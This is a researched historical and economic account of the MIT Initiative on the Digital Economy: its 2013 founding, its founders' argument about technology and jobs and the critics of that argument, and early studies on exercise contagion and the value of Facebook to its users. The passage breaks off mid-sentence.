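# The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy: its founding in 2013 and its early years

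## What is the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and how did it begin?

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) is a research group at the Sloan School of Management, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the management researcher Andrew McAfee launched it in 2013 to study the digital economy, meaning economic activity that depends on computers, software, data and networks. Its researchers study how this activity affects jobs, companies and incomes. They also hold conferences, teach, and host fellows from outside MIT, according to the IDE's *About Us* page. The *IDE Digital Brochure* (2025) lists two MBA courses in which student teams work on business problems and data from the IDE's supporters. Many of those supporters are companies, and the IDE calls itself Sloan's largest corporate-sponsored research initiative.

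### The Center for Digital Business

The IDE began inside an older Sloan center, the Center for eBusiness, and later absorbed it. MIT opened the center in 1999, during the dot-com boom. The IT History Society describes it as a research partnership with industry, for faculty, students and sponsors interested in internet-enabled business. In April 1999 MIT News reported that a new Sloan education program in electronic commerce and marketing would take its first students that fall. By February 2000 the school had also started a five-year, $10 million research program with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and the new center was drawing more than $4 million a year from nearly 20 sponsors, according to MIT News' *Sloan School, Arthur Andersen launch lab*.

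Companies sponsored the center, and its faculty researched questions that mattered to the sponsors. In one early example, MasterCard agreed in 2000 to fund a $5 million laboratory for research on payment technology at the MIT Media Lab and to become a high-level sponsor of the center at Sloan. Sloan faculty would study pricing, shoppers' behavior and business models for electronic markets, according to MIT News' *MasterCard funds new lab at Media Lab, Sloan program* (2000). By May 2005 the center had worked with more than 50 sponsors on more than 60 projects, which involved nearly half of Sloan's faculty. David Verrill, its executive director, gave those figures in the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium's *Business 2.0* (2005), the program of a yearly conference for chief information officers that the center co-hosted.

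Two years later the center had been renamed the Center for Digital Business (CDB). The MIT CIO Symposium's *Networks for Competitive Advantage* (2007) lists Glen Urban as its chairman, Brynjolfsson as director and Verrill as executive director. Urban, a marketing professor and Sloan's dean from 1993 to 1998, studied how companies can win customers' trust online, in projects with Intel, General Motors, BT and the Japanese bank Suruga. In the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium's *The Transformational CIO* (2013), Verrill thanked 17 sponsors, which still included General Motors and Suruga.

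Verrill wrote there that the center tried to match its sponsors' expectation of economic benefit with academic leadership. That works well for questions companies want answered, such as how to sell things online. It is less obvious which company would sponsor a study of the workers whom computers had replaced, and the IDE's founders went looking for foundations and individual donors as well. (One foundation, Markle, was already on the center's 2013 list.)

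### The founders' earlier research

Brynjolfsson came to the subject through a puzzle about productivity, or output per hour of work. American companies bought many computers in the 1970s and 1980s to get more done per hour, yet the country's productivity grew slowly. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Robert Solow, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, first drew attention to it and later urged Brynjolfsson to write a review of the research.

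The paradox has several possible explanations. Computers may have been a poor investment. The official figures may miss what computers add, since faster service and a wider choice of goods are hard to count as output. Or the gains may be real but slow to arrive, because a company has to reorganize before a computer does it much good. For example, showing a retailer's store managers each day's sales on a screen adds little until the company lets them place orders without approval from headquarters.

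Brynjolfsson emphasized reorganization, which was already a subject of the doctoral thesis he finished at MIT in 1991. Later studies found that companies that invested more in information technology (IT) were also more productive, and that IT was most likely to raise productivity in companies with the business processes and skilled people to go with it. These are correlations, so some of the effect may come from good managers, who buy computers and also do most other things better. But they suggest why two companies with the same machines could get such different results.

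McAfee's work was closer to everyday management. After earning four degrees at MIT and a doctorate at Harvard Business School, McAfee taught at Harvard, and was still listed as an associate professor there in the program of the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium (2008). McAfee's 2009 book, *Enterprise 2.0*, draws on case studies to show how companies use the web's collaborative tools. By 2013 McAfee was the CDB's associate director and a principal research scientist at Sloan.

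Brynjolfsson had co-edited *Understanding the Digital Economy* in 2000 and published *Wired for Innovation* in 2009, according to a biography from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Both founders mainly studied what companies gained from their technology. Jobs were mostly a side issue, though Brynjolfsson had co-written a 2002 paper on computers and the demand for skilled labor.

### The launch in 2013

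In October 2011, Brynjolfsson and McAfee published *Race Against the Machine*, a short book on how technology was leaving many workers behind. The fullest account of what happened next is a blog post by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who later became one of the IDE's Digital Fellows, its name for affiliates who work elsewhere. Because of that connection and the post's friendly tone, it is better evidence for the order of events than for how much the new initiative mattered.

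In December 2012 the CDB held a roundtable on work and value in the digital economy, to discuss where jobs were likely to come from. Nobody there could settle the question, and Wladawsky-Berger summarized the answer as "we truly don't know". On January 13, 2013, Brynjolfsson and McAfee appeared in a segment of CBS's *60 Minutes* in which the correspondent Steve Kroft talked about kiosks replacing airline ticket agents and cash machines replacing bank tellers.

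News of the initiative was out within three weeks of the broadcast. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of Wladawsky-Berger's post on February 2, and ETCentric's *MIT Initiative Explores Impact of Emerging Digital Economy* (2013) followed on February 8. The ETCentric article took most of its material from Wladawsky-Berger, so it is not independent confirmation of his account, but its date helps show when the news spread.

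At first MIT called the project the Initiative *for* the Digital Economy. The research blog beSpacific reproduced part of the online announcement, in which MIT presented the initiative as building on more than a decade of work at the CDB. The initiative aimed to analyze how digital technology could affect business, the economy and society; to involve students and faculty in educational programs on the subject; and to advise industry and policymakers on the digital economy and job growth. One line that Wladawsky-Berger quoted closely resembles Brynjolfsson's research on computers and productivity: "While technology is advancing rapidly, organizations and skills advance slowly." In the earlier research, the delay mainly hurt the company that had bought the computers, whereas now it also hurt workers.

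The launch then continued for months. On May 22, Verrill told the CIO Symposium's audience that Brynjolfsson and McAfee were developing the initiative and that it was just launching. Sloan announced it again in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New MIT Sloan Initiative Targets the Digital Economy* (2013), dated July 9. By then it had its present name and four research areas. Brynjolfsson, who had just described the plans at the CDB's annual meeting, spoke of adding to the faculty, curriculum and research, and of support from individuals, foundations and companies.

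The founding belongs in 2013, though documents from the next two years can suggest 2014. In the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium's *Lead Your Digital Enterprise Forward* (2014), Verrill wrote of launching "a new Initiative on the Digital Economy", and Wladawsky-Berger was still calling it new that September. Verrill (2015), in *Platform Strategy Summit*, named *The Second Machine Age* as the "catalyst" for the launch. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee published that book in January 2014, about a year after the IDE was first announced, so it can't have prompted the founding. It was a bestseller, and it may well have helped them build up the IDE. The best case for 2014 is that the IDE started to look like a working organization that spring, when its leaders were using its name in their titles and holding conferences under it.

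Accounts also differ on whether the IDE belonged to Sloan or to the whole university. Wladawsky-Berger called it "university-wide", while Verrill and the July notice placed it at Sloan. Sloan is the better answer to who ran it, because both founders and the CDB staff who organized the launch worked there. "University-wide" fairly describes the participants. By 2016, Alex Pentland of the Media Lab headed one of the four research groups and David Autor of the economics department was among the researchers, according to the IDE's review of that year, *Leading the Conversation*.

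### Absorbing the center

For two years the CDB and the IDE existed side by side, with many of the same people in both. Their job titles in the CIO Symposium's programs show the change.

| | May 2013 | May 2014 | May 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | Director, CDB | Director, IDE | Director, IDE |
| Andrew McAfee | Associate Director, CDB | Co-Director, IDE | Co-Director, IDE |
| David Verrill | Executive Director, CDB | Executive Director, CDB | Executive Director, IDE |

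The founders moved to the IDE before the staff did. George Westerman, a research scientist who worked on how large companies adopt digital technology, still had a CDB title in 2014 and had an IDE title in 2015. Even the organizers of the 2014 symposium seem to have been unsure of the difference, since its chair welcomed Brynjolfsson and McAfee as CDB members in the same program that gave them IDE titles.

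Verrill said in the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium's *Inventing Your Future* (2015) that the CDB would formally become part of the IDE on July 1, 2015. On July 10 Verrill still thanked six companies as CDB sponsors, separately from the IDE's members, presumably because they had signed up with the old center. Three of the six, Capgemini Consulting, MassMutual and Suruga Bank, were IDE members by the end of 2016.

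### The early conferences

Conferences were the most visible part of the IDE's work during the merger. On April 4, 2014, it held a full-day conference in New York called "MIT and the Digital Economy: The Second Machine Age". Brynjolfsson moderated a panel on automation and the boundary between mind and machine. The speakers included Zoë Baird, president of the Markle Foundation, which had sponsored the CDB.

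MIT hosted a second conference named after the book in September. Wladawsky-Berger attended and wrote mostly about robots. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, talked about a future with a robot for every task. Julie Shah, who led a robotics group in the same laboratory, described a safety system that lets people work very close to ordinary industrial robots. Gill Pratt of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, showed videos of teams competing to build robots for disaster zones. Brynjolfsson's keynote covered the economics, contrasting rising output and profits with falling employment. Wladawsky-Berger was impressed by the research but doubted that fully self-driving cars would be on ordinary city streets within a decade or so.

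Two more specialized annual meetings also began in 2014. One was a summit for executives on platforms, which are businesses such as Airbnb that connect buyers with sellers. The other was the Conference on Digital Experimentation, for researchers who run large randomized experiments online. The October 2016 conference drew nearly 200 people and had nearly 60 presentations.

By its own count, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) held 16 events for 2,215 people in 2016, and two new events nearly tripled the year's attendance. More than 250 people came to a March conference about on-demand work, the kind people find through an app. Nearly 1,000 attended the awards ceremony for the Inclusive Innovation Challenge, a prize for organizations that use technology to widen economic opportunity. If the total includes the ceremony, that one event drew more than two-fifths of the year's audience,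 and attendance at the IDE's ordinary conferences grew much less than total attendance.

The teaching also grew, but on a smaller scale. Over three years, about 150 students from at least 12 MIT departments worked on 44 projects in the Analytics Lab, a project course for master's students. In July 2016 the IDE added its first online course for executives, on platform businesses, and more than 500 people took it in two sessions that year.

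The conferences kept growing. In 2019 they drew more than 7,000 people on five continents, according to the initiative's *2019 Annual Report* (2020). That year Brynjolfsson, still the director, testified about AI and the future of work to a US House committee.

Brynjolfsson left MIT for Stanford University in July 2020. Sinan Aral, a Sloan professor who had led the IDE's research on social networks and online experiments, took over as director that year.

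## What problem was it founded to study, and was the diagnosis right?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted the IDE to study why many American workers were falling behind while technology and output advanced. They had already argued in *Race Against the Machine* that the cause was computers improving faster than workers could learn new skills and companies could reorganize. They were right that typical incomes had stagnated. But in the years after the IDE's launch, incomes grew a good deal and employment recovered. Economists still disagree about how much of the earlier stagnation technology caused.

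### The argument of *Race Against the Machine*

*Race Against The Machine* came out of the slow recovery from the recession of 2007–2009. By 2010 American investment in equipment and software had returned to 95% of its peak, yet companies were hiring few people. In a summary of the book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) discussed competing explanations. Some economists blamed an ordinary, if severe, downturn. Others, whom the two called stagnationists, thought that innovation had slowed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee agreed with the stagnationists that median income had stopped growing robustly, but argued that the cause was innovation too fast for many people to keep up with.

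Their argument starts with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles regularly, usually about every 18 months. To show the effect of repeated doubling, they borrow a story from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first 32 squares together hold about 4.3 billion grains, roughly the harvest of one large field. The 33rd holds one grain more than the first 32 combined, and the whole board holds about 18 quintillion, a pile bigger than Mount Everest.

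Brynjolfsson and McAfee then estimated when computing had reached the second half of the board, in a chapter reproduced in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012). They started from 1958, when the US government began counting information technology as a category of business investment. Thirty-two doublings of 18 months each take 48 years, which gives 2006. But the date depends heavily on the doubling time. With Moore's original 12 months it would be 1990, and with 24 months it would be 2022. The choice of the 32nd doubling is also arbitrary. The chessboard explains well why steady progress can surprise people, but it isn't evidence of a turning point in 2006.

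Brynjolfsson and McAfee next argued that machines had begun to do work that seemed to need people. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given driving in traffic as an example of a task computers could not easily take over. In a DARPA race for driverless vehicles that year, the best entrant covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile desert course. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human involvement, and 140,000 with only minor help. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's other examples included Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and software that translated customers' chat messages. In one company's test, about 90% of the software's users found the translations good enough.

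They wrote too early that the challenge of driving had "largely been met". Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. Some experts were too pessimistic. In MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013), the MIT roboticist John Leonard predicted that "the semiautonomous taxi will still have a driver".

Computers, like steam engines and electricity, are what economists call a general purpose technology: they are useful in almost every industry and lead to further inventions there. To benefit from one, companies have to reorganize, as Brynjolfsson had long emphasized, and workers have to learn new skills. Americans managed this when millions left farming for factories and services. Brynjolfsson and McAfee feared that digital technology was moving too quickly, and into too many occupations at once, for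 the adjustment to go as well this time. They didn't predict the end of work, but they wanted entrepreneurs to invent businesses in which people worked with machines, and they wanted better education, especially in leadership, teamwork and creativity.

### Winners and losers

New technology can make a country richer while making some of its people poorer. Brynjolfsson's (2015) slides for a talk, *AI and Economics*, list three pairs of winners and losers: highly skilled versus less skilled workers, capital versus labor, and superstars versus everyone else.

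In *The Great Decoupling* (2015), a *Harvard Business Review* interview by Bernstein and Raman, the two founders explained how each gap opens. Payroll software and factory automation replace clerks and machine operators, while data analysis and fast communications make engineers and designers more productive. American college graduates' wages rose from the early 1980s even though there were many more graduates, which suggests that demand for them grew faster than supply.

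Income shifts from workers to owners of capital when machines become cheaper and companies buy more of them instead of hiring. The labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits, had held steady in the United States for decades but fell sharply after 2000. McAfee cited research by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found a decline in 42 of 59 countries and attributed it to cheaper equipment.

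Superstars gain because a digital product costs almost nothing to copy, so the best one can serve a whole market. Someone who writes a tax program might earn millions while accountants lose work. Between 1995 and 2007, the top 0.01% of Americans increased their share of national income from 3% to 6%. Brynjolfsson acknowledged that tax cuts and the growth of very large companies had also helped the people at the top.

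For about three decades after World War II, output per person, productivity, jobs and median household income in the United States rose together. Median income began to falter in the 1980s, and job growth weakened after 2000, while output and productivity kept rising. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called this pattern the Great Decoupling. One of Brynjolfsson's favorite charts plotted productivity and total employment, which diverged around 2000.

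The name describes a gap between productivity and employment but does not establish its cause, and even the date the gap began is uncertain. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's Not About the Machines*, a reply to a newspaper article by the two founders, dated the start of the gap to more than 30 years earlier. If that is right, its cause was at work well before the technologies in the book.

The IDE's mission followed closely from this argument. MIT's 2013 announcement, which beSpacific reproduced, directed readers to the book for the issues the initiative would address. The first objective, rigorous analysis, was needed because nobody knew how many of the missing jobs technology had eliminated. Education was a response to the shortage of skills, and recommendations to industry and policymakers were a response to the slow pace of companies and institutions.

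### Taking the argument to Washington and Silicon Valley

The founders looked for an audience before the research was done. On May 3, 2013, Brynjolfsson spoke to the US president's science advisers (PCAST) in a session on what was happening to American jobs. PCAST's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2013) lists two other speakers, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and Dan Swinney, director of a labor research center.

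In January 2015 Brynjolfsson took the subject to AI researchers at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The talk began with steam engines, which supplied physical power and mostly complemented workers, who were still needed to control them. Computers supply mental power, and Brynjolfsson left open whether they would complement people or replace them. The talk then covered recent progress in AI, the Great Decoupling and the three pairs of winners and losers. On a slide titled "The Hard Truth", Brynjolfsson stated that no economic law guarantees that most people will benefit from digital progress. The slides ended with the IDE and a request for the audience's concerns and questions. The following month, Brynjolfsson and McAfee presented much the same material at a Hamilton Project forum,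 with slides titled *The Future of Work in the Machine Age* (2015).

That June they and 14 other people published an open letter, which appears in full in MIT Technology Review as *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*. It grew out of a meeting in Silicon Valley, according to an email from Brynjolfsson quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who added his own name as a supporter. The signatories called the digital revolution "the best economic news on the planet", but wrote that its benefits had been very uneven. They rejected the question of whether robots would "eat our jobs", because it treated people as powerless to influence the outcome.

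The letter makes three proposals. Governments should change policy on education, infrastructure, entrepreneurship, trade, immigration and research, and begin discussing deeper reforms, for example to taxes and benefits. Business leaders should find ways of organizing companies that create opportunity as well as profit. Researchers should study the economic effects of digital technology. An accompanying research agenda includes better measures than GDP, forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and when, and the effects of a basic income.

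The signatories included Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, the investor Vinod Khosla, and the economists Laura Tyson and Michael Spence. Half of the 16 came from technology companies or firms that invest in them, and none represented a labor union. The policy list leaves out unions and the minimum wage, although the research agenda includes their role in inequality.

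### Was the median worker poorer than in 1997?

MIT wrote in the 2013 announcement, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, that productivity, wealth and profits were at record highs, but that the median American worker was "poorer than in 1997" and fewer people had jobs. The latest official income figures at the time were for 2011. The table compares inflation-adjusted incomes for 2011 with those for 1997 and later years.

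| | 1997 | At the announcement | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median personal income (2022 dollars) | $32,260 | $33,650 (2011) | $40,480 (2022) |
| Median household income (2024 dollars) | about $67,700 | $67,410 (2011) | $83,730 (2024) |
| People employed | 130 million | 142 million (2012) | 161 million (2024) |
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | 64% | 59% (2012) | 60% (2024) |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | 81% | 76% (2012) | 81% (2024) |

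The personal incomes are from FRED's *Real Median Personal Income in the United States* (2023), which uses Census Bureau data. The later household figures are from FRED's *Real Median Household Income in the United States* (2025). The 1997 figure is from GOBankingRates, rescaled to the same year's dollars as the others. The employment figures are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

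The claim was wrong about personal income, since the median was about 4% higher in 2011 than in 1997. It would have been right if it had started from 1998, when the median was $33,850. In 2015 Brynjolfsson did start from 1998, but for household income. Median household income was 0.5% lower in 2011 than in 1997, a difference too small to mean much. Neither measure is ideal, because the personal figure includes pensioners and the household figure depends on how many people live together.

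Earnings for "the median worker" also moved in opposite directions for men and women. Among people in full-time, year-round jobs, the median for men fell from $50,622 in 1973 to $48,202 in 2011, while the median for women rose from $28,699 to $37,118, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *By the numbers*. So the announcement described a real problem poorly. Fourteen years of almost no growth is a bad result, even if the typical person hadn't become poorer.

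More people were employed than in 1997, but they made up a smaller share of the population. Some of the drop came from aging. But the employed share of people aged 25 to 54, which aging mostly doesn't affect, fell by about five percentage points, so the problem was serious.

It did not last. By 2024 the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs was back to about its 1997 level. Median personal income rose 22% between 2012 and 2019, though a change to the survey's questions accounts for a small part of that increase. Computers kept improving during those years, which suggests that the weak economy after 2007 had done more of the damage than Brynjolfsson and McAfee allowed. The comparison with 1997 was still on the IDE's website in March 2016 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2016).

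The latest figures are less encouraging, because nearly all the growth in median household income since the IDE's founding took place in its first seven years. The median reached a record $87,460 in 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). That was 2.6% more than in 2024 but only 2.5% more than in 2019, according to CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* (2026).

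### The critics

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, disputed the premise that innovation had sped up. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water had changed life far more than computers had, and that the computer's main boost to productivity had ended by about 2004.

The productivity figures strongly supported Gordon. Productivity reaches a record high in most years, as it did in 2013, so the relevant measure is how fast it grows. If machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour worked should have been rising quickly, and it wasn't. In the 2013 MIT Technology Review article, the MIT economist David Autor similarly doubted that productivity had grown robustly in the previous decade. If it hadn't, poor job growth might simply reflect a sluggish economy.

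In an interview with Bernstein and Raman two years later, Brynjolfsson agreed that productivity growth had been low since the mid-2000s. Besides the recession, he offered two explanations familiar from the productivity paradox: official figures miss some of the benefits of digital technology, such as free access to Wikipedia, and the rest take time to arrive. American productivity also grew slowly from 1906 to 1928, while businesses were adopting electricity, and then rose sharply.

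The delay is plausible, but it is a problem for *Race Against the Machine*. If the new machines had not yet made companies much more productive, it is hard to see how they could already have replaced workers on a large scale. The expected surge had not clearly arrived a decade later, either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth at 1.9% for the year to the third quarter of 2025, close to the average since World War II.

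The labor economists Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt raised a different objection in *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013). Mishel was president of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that receives some of its money from unions. They examined the theory that computers had raised inequality by eliminating middle-wage occupations. They found that those occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, long before wage inequality began to rise sharply, and that most of the rise was between people in the same occupation. They put more weight on policy and bargaining power, including weaker unions and a minimum wage that had not kept up with prices.

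Brynjolfsson's best reply was that inequality had also grown in Sweden, Finland and Germany, which have very different social policies, so there was probably a common cause, and he thought it was technology. But the gap between productivity and median pay varied a great deal from country to country. *Building Better Jobs in an Age of Intelligent Machines*, an article on the IDE's own website, says the United States had the fourth-largest gap among 24 countries, well ahead of Germany, France and the United Kingdom. It quotes an MIT report that attributed much of the difference to American policy choices and the loss of workers' "voice". Technology may have pushed wages in the same direction everywhere, while national policy determined how far they moved.

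An MIT group found that American productivity grew by 75% from 1973 to 2016 while the median wage grew by only 11%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Power to the People*. These figures support the founders' concern about who benefits from growth, whatever caused the gap.

The labor share doesn't settle the cause either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate put it at 53.8% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could have caused the fall, but so could competition from low-wage countries, weaker unions or the growing market power of large companies. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from China explained only about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment.

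Autor's main disagreement with the founders was over the number of jobs. He accepted that computers had replaced many clerks and production workers, and that job growth had shifted toward both high-paid and low-paid work. But he argued that when a machine takes over one task, workers often become more valuable in the tasks that remain, and lower prices can increase demand for what they produce. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) gives the example of bank tellers, whom *60 Minutes* had presented as being replaced by cash machines. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet there were slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, and tellers spent more time selling other services. This is a strong argument against assuming that automation reduces employment, though it depends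 on people remaining better than machines at something customers will pay for.

### Young workers and AI

Brynjolfsson returned to the question at Stanford with much better data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), written with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It sorted occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do, and followed employment by age after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline.

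The 13% figure controls for changes that affected a whole company, so struggling employers alone can't explain it. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the work. This is closer to direct evidence of technology displacing workers than anything in *Race Against the Machine*, which relied mostly on national trends and impressive machines. But it isn't an experiment, and there is another possible explanation. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and companies that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic may have cut back on beginners first. The researchers found similar results after leaving out technology companies, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

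Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole labor market and found no clear disruption. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), they reported that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. Both studies' findings could be right, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a sharp fall in their employment would barely change the national figures. Both use data from 2025 or earlier, so neither can measure the effect of the more capable AI released since.

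## Who did the early research, and what did they find?

Economists and management scholars from across MIT did most of the IDE's early research. Their best-documented findings concern how runners influence their friends and how much people value free online services. Questions about jobs and wages led to the IDE's founding, but less of the early research addressed them than one would expect, and the main results came later.

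### From four areas to four pillars

When Sloan announced the IDE in July 2013, it named four areas of research, according to the IDE's notice: the future of work, big data, business model transformation, and networks. By 2016 these had become four groups, which the IDE called research pillars. Verrill listed their heads and main researchers in slides for the July 2016 platform summit.

| Area in 2013 | Pillar in 2016 | Head | Other researchers |
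|---|---|---|---|
| Future of work | Productivity, employment and inequality | Erik Brynjolfsson | David Autor, Tom Kochan, Roberto Rigobon, Neil Thompson |
| Business model transformation | New digital business models | Andrew McAfee | Christian Catalini, Geoffrey Parker, Scott Stern, George Westerman |
| Networks | Social analytics and digital experimentation | Sinan Aral | Dean Eckles, Renée Gosline, Glen Urban |
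| Big data | Big data and information privacy | Alex "Sandy" Pentland | Stuart Madnick, Michael Siegel, Catherine Tucker |

Three of the matches are fairly obvious from the names. The match for Networks is less clear, but Aral studied how behavior spreads through social networks, and no other pillar fits his work as well.

Brynjolfsson's group asked what the future workforce would look like and how skills and institutions could keep up with technology. It also wanted a better way to measure the health of an economy, according to MIT IDE's *Productivity, Employment, and Inequality*. McAfee's group studied how digital companies organize themselves and make money. Aral's group studied how people influence one another online, often through experiments, and Pentland's group studied who should control the data people leave behind.

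The same four people still headed the pillars in 2019, though a 2018 MIT IDE brochure listed Pentland's under a new name, "Big Data and Human-AI". In May 2020 the IDE announced six new research groups with that year's annual report, and by 2025 it had seven groups.

### Staff, affiliates and fellows

Most of the researchers listed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) worked elsewhere at MIT. The IDE's review of 2016 named 13 researchers besides its four heads. Only Westerman, Deborah Soule and Wang Jin had IDE job titles. Nine of the others worked elsewhere in Sloan, and Autor was in the economics department. The list also included 14 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, several of whom ran their own projects or shared them with a professor. Kochan, who studies labor relations, was on Verrill's slides in July but not on the year-end list.

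The 14 Digital Fellows were less closely involved. They come from universities, business, government and the press, and give the IDE their time and advice, according to MIT IDE's *IDE Digital Fellows*. In 2016 they included the economists Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto and Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School, the Reuters reporter Tim Aeppel, and Alan Davidson, who directed digital economy policy at the US Department of Commerce. The title was also a way to keep in touch with people who left. By 2018, six of the 2016 students and postdocs had taken jobs elsewhere and become Digital Fellows, according to the staff list in MIT IDE's *2018 in Review*.

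The IDE's membership was so loose that it shouldn't be credited with everything its affiliates published. Autor, for instance, was listed as an affiliate but was a prominent critic of the founders' views on jobs, and his papers shouldn't be counted as IDE research just because he was on the list. The projects described below are more closely connected to the IDE, which paid for them, presented them at its annual conference or described them as its own.

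### Do running habits spread between friends?

People who run a lot tend to have friends who run a lot. They may encourage each other, they may have become friends because they both liked running, or they may live in the same city and go out on the same sunny days. The difference matters to anyone planning a health campaign, because the benefits would spread from the people it reaches to their friends only if friends influence each other.

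In *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, Aral and Nicolaides (2017) tried to separate influence from similarity using five years of data from about 1.1 million fitness tracker users, who had run about 359 million kilometers. Whenever users connected their devices, the platform showed their new runs to their friends, and users could not share only their good runs. This made the data more reliable than surveys about exercise.

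In a simple comparison, a runner ran 5.3 minutes longer when the runner's friends ran 10 minutes longer, even after Aral and Nicolaides allowed for differences such as age, gender, weight and country. This suggested that friends strongly influenced the runner, but a shared taste for running or the same sunny weather could also have explained the result.

So they used the weather. In Scientific American's *Healthy Behavior Can Spread Like Illness*, Aral explained that if rain in New York changes how much people run in San Diego, the likely reason is that New Yorkers stayed indoors and their friends in San Diego noticed.

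Aral and Nicolaides first used the weather where a runner's friends lived to predict how much those friends would run on a given day. They then tested whether the runner ran more on days when the prediction was high, adjusting for the runner's own weather. Because the prediction was based only on the friends' weather, it didn't reflect shared tastes or the runner's influence on the friends.

This works only if the two places have unrelated weather. Chicago's weather is typically unrelated to Boston's on the same day, but it helps predict Boston's weather the next day. Aral and Nicolaides could therefore use that pair of cities to study influence on the same day, but not on the next. They had both locations and weather records for about 2.1 million friendships, of which between 600,000 and 1.2 million were usable, depending on the calculation.

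They found that when friends ran 10 minutes more, this caused a runner to run about 3 minutes more, and when friends ran an extra kilometer, it caused the runner to go about 0.3 kilometers farther. The effect weakened over the next two days.

The simple comparison overestimated influence by 72% to 81%, so more than two-fifths of the apparent influence came from something else. I think this is the study's most useful finding for other researchers, since many earlier claims about "contagious" behavior relied on similar comparisons.

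Less active runners influenced their more active friends more than the other way round, perhaps because the more active runners did not want to lose their lead. Men were influenced by both men and women, but women were influenced only by other women. Friends from separate social circles also had more influence than the same number of friends who all knew each other, which is evidence against the theory that a demanding habit such as exercise spreads best within a close-knit group.

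Two checks support the main result. Friends' future running had no effect on a runner's behavior today, and unconnected people had no effect on each other. But the method assumes that a friend's weather affects the runner only through the friend's running. A friend stuck indoors might also send more messages, which could affect the runner too. Aral and Nicolaides also had no record of who looked at whose runs. Their estimate applies to tracker users with friends in other cities, and mostly to the effect of friends who skip runs in bad weather. It is weak evidence about people who don't already run.

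The IDE listed the study among its 2016 projects and published a research brief on it by Aral and Nicolaides. MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society also promoted the work on its website, in *How exercise is "contagious" in social networks*.

Aral next studied how news spreads on Twitter, working with Soroush Vosoughi and Deb Roy of the Media Lab. They analyzed about 126,000 true and false stories that some 3 million people had shared between 2006 and 2017, and found that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones. Aral presented the work at the IDE's conference in May 2017, and *Science* published it in March 2018.

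Aral and Nicolaides relied on the weather because they could not randomly assign people to go running. Websites can easily run a similar kind of experiment by showing different pages to different users, and the Conference on Digital Experimentation (CODE) focused on such experiments. Aral, Brynjolfsson, Pentland and Eckles organized the 2018 meeting, which brought together economists, computer scientists and sociologists. It was only slightly larger than the 2016 meeting, so CODE remained a conference for specialists while the IDE's other events grew.

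### What is Facebook worth to its users?

Brynjolfsson had argued that official statistics miss much of what people gain from digital technology. Gross domestic product (GDP) included sales of the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but it includes almost nothing for Wikipedia, which is free and has far more readers. If people switch from *Britannica* to Wikipedia, GDP can fall even though they are better off.

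In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni tried to put a monetary value on such services. The IDE paid for the research with a grant from the Markle Foundation. At the 2017 IDE conference, Avinash Gannamaneni, then an IDE researcher, also presented work on measuring consumers' well-being.

The researchers asked how much money people would need to give up Facebook, rather than how much they would pay to use it. In the summers of 2016 and 2017, they offered 2,885 American Facebook users a choice between keeping the service and leaving it for a month in return for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000. To discourage careless answers, the researchers promised to carry out the choice of one person in 200, and to check that anyone they paid stayed off Facebook.

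They then estimated how the odds of keeping Facebook, meaning the share of people who kept it divided by the share who gave it up, changed with the size of the offer. For 2016 the equation was:

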